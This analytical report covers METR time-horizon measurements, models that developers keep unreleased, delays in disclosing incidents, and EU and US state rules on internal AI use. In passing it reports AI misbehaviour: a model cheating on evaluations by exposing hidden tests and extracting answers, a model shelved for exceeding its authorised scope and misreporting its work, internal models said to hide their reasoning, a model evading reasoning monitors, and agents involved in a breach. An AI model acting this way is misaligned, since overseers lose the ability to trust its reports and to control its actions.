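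One way round that is to use problems nobody has solved. Epoch AI has built a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős from questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. A public catalogue lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 remain unsolved. An unsolved problem has no answer for a model to memorise, and a set this large should take longer to run out. But nobody knows how hard such a problem is until someone solves it. If a model solved ten in a month, it might be far better than its predecessors, or the ten might be easy problems that mathematicians had neglected.

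## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the same work, which is a more familiar unit than the points on Epoch's index. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in that human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It usually finishes them several times faster than a person would, so the horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended.

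### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours. METR turns results on these tasks into a horizon in four steps:

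1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. If there is no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the logarithm of the task's length.
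4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50% whatever the slope. The larger *β* is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always complete some of them and always fail others. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An analyst who knows only a model's horizon cannot tell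 which group a particular dangerous task would fall into.

### Reliability on long tasks

On the original tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Putting the 80% figure into the formula gives (27/289)^*β* = 1/4, so *β* is about 0.58. This value and the 50% horizon determine the rest of the curve.

| Task length | Predicted success rate |
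|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 22% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 11% |

The slope is so shallow that the model would sometimes succeed at tasks far longer than its horizon but would rarely be dependable, even on short tasks. Taken literally, the curve puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed. METR also points out in the note that some work is not worth automating if the success rate is below 98%.

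The figures for a week and a month are extrapolations, because no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler rule, in which a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task's length. Under this rule, with a half-life of 289 minutes, Opus 4.5 would complete about one week-long task in 300, whereas the logistic curve predicts more than one in five. Its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, well above METR's estimate of 27 minutes.

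The slope also affects warning time. If the slope stays the same, a model's horizon must grow almost elevenfold before its success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 80%. That is 3.4 doublings, which would take 10 months if the horizon doubled every 89 days and 22 months if it doubled every 196. A state that needed a dependable system could have to wait a year or two after the first successes, which would give its rivals time to respond. But retrying would shorten the wait where failed attempts do little harm and are easy to notice.

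### Estimates before and after March 2026

METR revised its estimates twice in early 2026. In January, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained that the curve-fitting program had mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

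The table lists the two sets of figures separately. Most of the corrected figures are rounded values from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released or announced | Enlarged suite, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – |
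| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | At least 16 hours |

The later figures are much less precise than they look. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. When METR counted the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's results had improved. This happened because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for mistakes on easy tasks.

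Other reasonable choices of tasks can also lower the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, the range of the best models of 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could raise its score by training for them, perhaps unintentionally. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' time horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

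### Doubling times

*Time Horizon 1.1* gives three doubling times, depending on which models the trend includes. The last column shows how long a 12-hour horizon would take to grow to 167 hours, or one working month.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 25 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16 months |
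| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 11 months |

Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, AI would reach a horizon of one working month around January 2027 at the fastest rate and in early 2028 at the slowest. But at the fastest rate, it would take 15 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, and 4 months if it was 66 hours. METR's corrected figures imply that Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% reliability is about 70 minutes, so reaching a working month at that reliability would take 21 months at the fastest rate and 46 at the slowest.

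The doubling times predate the March correction, but the correction would change them little, because a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling. The choice of tasks matters more. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR also had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. If researchers overestimated how long the others take, the trend overstates the recent acceleration.

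*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. Kwa and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that models share the errors. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon at once, so the slope of the trend is better known than any point on it. This argument works well for a trend over several years, but less well for a change over a few months, which may rest on two or three models.

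Forecasters disagree about how long the faster rate will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It links the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, and argues that developers cannot keep increasing the compute they use for it so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of their total. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes underestimating progress. The long-run trend had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours early in the year.

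*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend lines for task length to 2,000 hours, or one working year, and warns that the dates it gives are extrapolations. Its error bands reflect the choice of models but not uncertainty about the tasks.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails at enough long tasks. When Mythos Preview's horizon reached at least 16 hours, the suite had few long tasks that the model failed. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" soon after the suite's release.

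The task suite reached its ceiling before the horizon reached the length that Sarma and colleagues set as a trigger for reconsidering longer timelines, which was a software project of several weeks. Even two working weeks are 80 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the 50% horizon would reach 80 hours around October 2026 at the fastest growth rate and in the summer of 2027 at the slowest. The suite could not have confirmed either, because all its tasks were shorter than 40 hours.

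Cheating made the ceiling a bigger problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions included hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

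| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest values differ by more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at the fastest rate. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. It relied on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research.

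No way of scoring cheating is obviously correct for strategic warning. An employer who wanted a working program would count attempts that involved cheating as failures, but a government worried about cyberattacks would be more interested in how the model broke into the test, even though METR did not design the task to measure that.

### Newer tests with longer tasks

METR has since changed its methods. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, METR (2026) chose five tasks relevant to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

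In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a broader update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

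In two of the new tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Its researchers judged none of the designs useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did. Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

If the weakness in judgement lasts, horizons on coding tasks could reach months while people still have to choose which research is worth doing. But METR staff's assessments of models' judgement are harder to compare over time than coding results. A program can mark a coding task the same way every year, whereas staff may disagree about what counts as a useful evaluation, or expect more as models improve.

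### Horizons as an early warning

The main argument for watching horizons is that they rise before economic effects appear. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, far less than most companies need to adopt a new model. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a commentary, says that American companies will not hand over control on the strength of even Mythos Preview's record horizon alone. An analyst who waits for productivity figures would therefore learn of an advance much later than one who follows horizons.

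METR's tasks also include the programming and experimental work involved in building AI, where a self-reinforcing lead would probably begin. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and the UK AI Security Institute applies the same kind of measure to cyberattacks. Sarma and colleagues want governments to follow horizons in real time, along with other indicators such as privately held benchmarks and researchers' assessments of how much AI helps them.

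The main counterargument is that a horizon on software tasks may not carry over to other work. METR's January note gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. For some work, task length isn't a useful measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites studies in which the time a task takes humans poorly predicted AI success at understanding videos and at a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

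Ordinary software work also depends on knowledge that METR's tests leave out. Kwa and colleagues gave several real jobs from one of METR's own projects to outside contractors, who needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took the staff less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed it in all 30 attempts. Those models are old, and six jobs are a small sample, but the example shows that a task can be short for an experienced employee and long for a newcomer.

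Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as limited resources and changing environments. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This suggests that horizons on tidy tasks can still indicate the speed of progress, even if they overstate the level of ability. The finding is weaker evidence about war, because almost none of the tasks involve an opponent and few penalize a single mistake.

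A more basic problem is that horizons rise in the diffusion case too. A company that sells coding agents to banks wants them to handle longer projects just as much as a company trying to automate its own research. Suppose an analyst assigns a 90% probability to horizons doubling in less than five months in the decisive-advantage case, and 70% in the diffusion case. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so observing such a doubling time would raise her estimate for the decisive-advantage case from 20% to 24%.

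### A pattern specific to a decisive lead

A steady exponential trend would not show whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology. A doubling time that kept shrinking, as in a self-reinforcing loop, would be better evidence. The doubling times in *Time Horizon 1.1* get shorter, from 196 days to 131 and then 89, but a single change from a slower rate to a faster one would produce the same sequence. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the data fit several shapes of growth. According to METR's note, changing the assumption about how fast the doublings speed up in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

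Even a sudden jump in the horizon would not show that the loop had begun. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and found little difference between those that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model's horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend, and METR's published estimates match their direct measure of AI ability almost exactly. But nobody knows whether there is a similar range beyond 30 hours where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. If there is, horizons might jump from a week to several months after a modest improvement. If tasks of that length are instead unusually hard for AI, horizons might stall while models keep improving.

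A widening gap between developers would be the pattern most specific to the decisive-advantage case. Suppose two companies start with the same horizon, and one doubles its horizon every 60 days while the other takes 120. After four months, the leader's horizon is twice its rival's, and the rival needs another four months to reach that length. After a year, the rival is a year behind. If both companies doubled at the same rate, a three-month lead would stay at three months, however long the horizons became.

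This gap would have to appear on messy tasks and tasks that require judgement as well as on coding, and last through several rounds of releases. Otherwise it might reflect only one company's better training for a familiar kind of test. Even a broad, lasting gap would be evidence only of a lead in AI, which the leader would still need to turn into military power. But it would be direct evidence of whether rivals can catch up, unlike the overall trend.

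No such gap appears in the public estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly took the lead from each other between August 2025 and February 2026, sometimes within a month or two, which favours the diffusion case. However, METR's estimates are usually uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. That is as large as the gap after four months in the example, although comparing models on the same tasks reduces the error. The tracker also covers only public models, and a developer that was pulling ahead might not release the model that showed its lead.

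## Models that developers keep unreleased

A developer can rely heavily on a model it never releases. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it releases the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits the term to systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that this narrower definition leaves out models that a company sells but also relies on for sensitive work, such as generating training data. Its broader definition is more useful for early warning, because a model can speed up its developer's research whether or not customers have it.

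Once a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from customers, researchers, journalists and competitors. Kwon and Casper point out that purely internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to disclose. Staff may have a more capable version than customers ever get. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models read private code or start training runs. An internal system can change continuously, without numbered versions, so even a complete list of a company's models would soon be out of date.

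### How far ahead an unreleased model could be

Suppose the horizons of a company's models double every *d* months, and the company releases each model *w* months after finishing it. The horizon of its best internal model will then be 2^(*w*/*d*) times that of its best public model.

| Delay before release | Horizons double every 4 months | Horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
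| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 3.3 |

The time horizons METR measures have doubled about every four months since 2023, and slightly faster than every seven months since 2019. If the best public model had a horizon of 12 hours and developers delayed releases by six months, an internal model would have a horizon of about 34 hours with a four-month doubling time, or 22 hours with a seven-month one.

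A constant delay before release makes public horizons too short but leaves their doubling time correct, while a changing delay distorts both. Suppose horizons double every four months inside a company, which lengthens its delay from two months to eight over a year. Its public models gain only six months of progress in that year, so an outsider would measure a doubling time of eight months. If the company then cut the delay back to two months over the next half-year, the outsider would see a full year of progress in six months and measure a doubling time of two months. A change in release policy could therefore be mistaken for a slowdown in research or the start of a self-reinforcing loop.

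Delaying a model's release also gives governments less warning. If an ability that points to a decisive lead appears inside a company a year before that lead, and a government needs nine months to respond, prompt release leaves the government three months to spare, while a six-month delay leaves it three months short.

An unreleased model puts its developer ahead only if rivals are not holding back equally good models. If two companies' public models look equally good, but only one company has held back a better model for six months, that company leads by a factor of 2.8 at the faster rate.

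### Why developers withheld particular models

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because hackers might misuse it. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company gave more than 40 organisations access in April and expected other developers to release similarly capable models in six to 18 months. Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that its own staff were already using the model heavily for coding and generating data.

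However, the company disclosed what the model could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" on many tests, and AISI tested the model on its simulated attacks. People who followed the subject therefore knew in April that the most advanced models had become more capable. Restricting access to a model delays the spread of its capabilities, but it delays warning only if the developer also withholds the test results.

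Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that the model also fell short in how it told users what work it had done. A shelved model may therefore be only slightly more capable than its predecessor, and withheld because it behaves worse.

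In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Many had proofs that a computer can check, but the company warned in its post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the rest could contain errors. Mathematicians could judge the work for themselves, but the manuscripts do not show how many attempts failed or how much computing the successful ones took. The collection is therefore better evidence that the model has an ability than of how reliable or expensive that ability is.

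The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* summarises an account by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of giving models open mathematical problems for more than a year. After OpenAI upgraded to a stronger model, staff watched answers to long-standing questions appear one after another in a single internal chat thread.

Anthropic gave a more routine explanation for not releasing an internal model it calls Model 2. The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff still use Model 2 heavily. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the company's description of the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was less confident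 in its risk assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests had saturated and no longer registered improvements, which can leave even a developer unsure how capable its own unreleased model is.

### How long the delays have been

The table gives the shortest delay consistent with public dates for each model. The middle columns show when the model certainly existed and what its developer did next.

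| Model | In existence by | Release | Delay of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June, when Anthropic announced Fable 5, a public model of the same class | 63 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | 3 September | 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | 50 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 6 October | Still unreleased on 24 November | 49 days |
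| Anthropic's Model 2 | 14 August | No plan to release it | – |

This evidence is thin because it covers only five models from two companies over eight months, and companies choose which unreleased models to mention. The dates in the second column mostly show when the public heard of a model, not when staff began using it. For example, Charnock and colleagues note Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which must have been before April.

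If horizons double every four months, a 27-day delay produces a 1.2-fold gap and a 63-day delay a 1.4-fold gap. The true delays were longer, but the table does not establish a gap as large as 2.8-fold, which would require a delay of about six months. A delay that long is plausible for a model that a developer never releases, but for other models it is still an assumption.

Official announcements can show when a released model first reached a capability level without showing when an unreleased model did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its "first externally released model" to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the threshold earlier.

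*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's internal figures for *log-perplexity*, a rare measurement that covers both released and unreleased models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that means the model gave the correct next piece a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%, and the model that began answering open mathematical problems scored about 0.76, or 47%.

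Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), sees in the chart a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. That gap is the most direct published evidence that OpenAI's best model is ahead of those it sells, but it does not show how much more the internal model can do. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. He expects new ones between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

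Log-perplexity also misses much of how models improve because it covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values despite nearly three years of rapid progress between them. An analyst relying on log-perplexity would have missed almost all of that progress. Companies also divide text into pieces differently and test on different data, so their figures are not comparable. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement.

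Charnock and colleagues want developers to report scores on tests of AI research after each major internal update, and at least every 90 days. Between major updates, the public scores could still be nearly 90 days old, long enough for horizons to grow 1.7-fold at the faster rate. But these scores would be far more current than those published only when a company releases a product.

### What insiders have said

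In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026), Mills described alarm inside both companies. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources "familiar with the internal debates". It also includes statements from company spokespeople and events that anyone can check, which support a narrower set of claims.

| Claim | Basis |
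|---|---|
| Unreleased models produced notable mathematics and took part in the Hugging Face breach | Public events |
| OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow releases | OpenAI spokesperson |
| Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security | Anthropic spokesperson |
| Unreleased models are "far more powerful" than public ones | Unnamed sources |
| Many employees no longer think the companies can release them safely | Unnamed sources |
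| The best internal models hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it | Unnamed sources |
| Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones | Unnamed sources |

The large number of sources makes it likely that the debate is real. They are less useful for judging the size of the gap between internal and released models, because the news report names no model and gives no scores to support the claim that internal systems are far more powerful. Worried people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. In August, Anthropic described Model 2 in much milder terms, though a stronger model could have appeared in the following three months.

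Tests of a released model give some support to the claim about hidden reasoning. OpenAI found in its own tests, which Zvi quotes, that GPT-6.2 Astra was in some cases better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. If the trend continues, developers will find it harder to establish what an unreleased model can do, and even honest disclosures will be less informative.

If a developer withholds a model because it fears how the model will behave, that does not indicate whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology. Every leading company could have a similar model that is too unruly to sell. A lasting decision to stop selling the best models would be stronger evidence, since the spread of AI depends on customers and rivals getting hold of them. According to Mills, that is one of the options under discussion, and neither company has announced it.

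### How long incidents took to become known

Outsiders can learn a little more about unreleased models than Kwon and Casper suggest, because some of these models have caused trouble outside the companies that built them. SiliconANGLE notes that an unreleased model carried out one of the breaches during Anthropic's internal tests. Such an event can reveal that a model exists and something about what it can do, but outsiders may have to wait months for the information.

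| Incident in 2026 | Date | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches during Anthropic's cyber tests | From April | Anthropic announced them on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| AI access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | Australia's government received a report on 10 September | 84 days |
| Breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July | 3 days |
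| OpenAI agents' part in that breach | 11–13 July | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on 26 August | 44 days |
| Incident in an OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI had reported it by 25 September | 5 days at most |

The Hugging Face breach became public quickly because the victim announced it. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after the announcement. Some of the delay in such cases therefore comes from developers not knowing what their systems have done. A rule requiring disclosure within three days of discovery would not have prevented that delay.

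Horizons that double every four months would have grown by about 60% in the 84 days before Australia's government received its report. By the time officials began to assess what the incident implied about AI, the system involved might no longer have been near the frontier.

OpenAI's disclosure in September was much faster than those of the spring and early summer incidents. Public attention after July may have made companies quicker to report, but one prompt disclosure is weak evidence of a lasting change. The table also understates the delays, because it can include only disclosed incidents.

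### Whether competition forces release

One objection is that no company can afford to keep its best model unreleased, because training is expensive, customers switch to better products, and investors want revenue. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* described this pressure in May 2025. Industry experts told CNBC that companies were cutting safety tests short to release models sooner, and OpenAI admitted that it had been wrong to release one model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off".

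The pressure was still strong in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. OpenAI warned in August that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, but began releasing the model less than a month later. Anthropic announced a public Mythos-class model two months after restricting Mythos Preview. OpenAI replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 within two months, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. In each case the developer held back for weeks or a few months, which largely fits the objection.

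But these releases did not include every capability. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this "selective access" and reports that the leading companies are converging on it. A developer can satisfy most customers with a model that writes code and financial reports while withholding the abilities that matter most for strategy. An outsider who tests the public version would underestimate the system, even if the company released it as soon as it was finished.

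Developers also have a reason to delay releasing models that are useful for their own research. Kwon and Casper argue that automating scarce expertise, including the work of building AI, can be too valuable to forgo, and that companies have strong incentives to use their most capable systems this way. The more a model speeds up research, the more its developer gains from using it before rivals can. Releasing a model also gives competitors a chance to train their own models on its answers, a practice known as *distillation*. OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2. A legal duty to report internal use would reveal some of this activity, but it would not change the incentive to keep models for internal use.

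Competition can also speed up training without speeding up release. In August, while OpenAI was slowing Astra's release, Anthropic concluded that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An analyst quoted in Axios' report on Model 2 thought that Anthropic would probably reach artificial general intelligence first if it alone continued developing models internally. A company that believed this would value every month of internal progress, whether or not it had a product ready.

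Delaying a release for safety reasons widens the gap between internal and public models because research continues in the meantime, while pausing training narrows it because internal models stop improving and public ones catch up. Both happened in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training of unreleased models, and OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from news that a company is "slowing down" whether they are seeing more or less of the frontier.

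The objection is strongest for ordinary commercial models, where a company earns little by waiting. It is weaker for a model that is dangerous to sell and useful for research, the kind most relevant to a decisive lead. It would be weaker still if companies could earn money from such a model without letting anyone else use it directly. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one approach under consideration is to offer outsiders limited applications for business, science and mathematics. A drug company could then buy a list of promising molecules, but neither the company nor its government could test the model that produced it.

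## What governments can see inside AI companies

If a developer never sells a model, a government can test it only if a law or an agreement gives it access. The United States government can pass laws that bind an American AI company, and government specialists test models under voluntary agreements. Other governments rely either on the company's business in their territory or on its goodwill. The public relies on what companies and governments publish. An indicator may therefore be visible to some of these observers and not others. If a new model's scores jump when American officials test it in a classified facility, the United States government has a warning, but the British government and the press may have none until the company releases the model.

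Kwon and Casper examined the main laws and bills on frontier AI as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight:

- scope, because a law may not clearly apply to a model that only staff use;
- one-off assessment, because a law may require checks at fixed points, while an internal model keeps changing;
- information asymmetry, because regulators need to know that a model exists before they can ask about it, and often only the company knows.

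Other dangerous industries face closer supervision. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing and results during it. By contrast, most of an AI company's duties begin when it releases a model.

### European law

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company sells or "puts into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that using a system internally in the EU probably brings it under the Act. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial development should not qualify.

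The Act classes frontier models as general-purpose AI models, and for these it refers only to placing a model on the market. Recital 97, an explanatory passage, partly fills this gap by counting a model as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal model that can read the company's code and start training runs arguably fits this description. But this reading is untested, and a company whose researchers all work in San Francisco might argue that its internal system is not in service in the EU.

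A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how the developers that sign it can comply. The most informative document it requires is the Model Report, which contains detailed test results and, as Charnock and colleagues note, must also describe how the developer has used the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. Developers must submit this report when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures, along with reports of any serious incidents. European officials would then not know what the company's best model can do. A broad reading of Recital 97 might entitle them to the full report, but the passage is untested.

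The Code also requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because the developer gave it more tools or computing power. This suits internal models better than a fixed date would. But the developer decides which changes are material. Suppose a company counts an update as material only if it doubles the model's odds of completing some task. If ten updates each raised the odds by 20%, none would count as material, but together they would multiply the odds by 6.2. A model that started with a 10% success rate would end at 41%.

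Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, including by requesting information from developers. Kwon and Casper object that such powers are of little use to officials who do not know what to request, or from whom. This objection is strong for unknown developers but weaker for well-known ones such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because an official could ask them for a list of the models their staff use. Whether a company would have to provide information about models outside the EU again depends on the scope of the rules.

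### State laws in America

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, explicitly mentions internal use. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, keeps these summaries confidential. It also requires reports of critical safety incidents to state whether internal use was involved. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

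The public gets the company's safety framework and a report on each new model at release. From January 2027 it will also get an annual report in which the Office of Emergency Services combines and anonymises the incidents it has reviewed, so readers will not learn which company was responsible for an incident. An incident reviewed just after one annual report might not appear in the next for nearly a year.

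New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical provisions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. Officials thus learn which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use internally. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it lacks SB 53's protections for whistleblowers.

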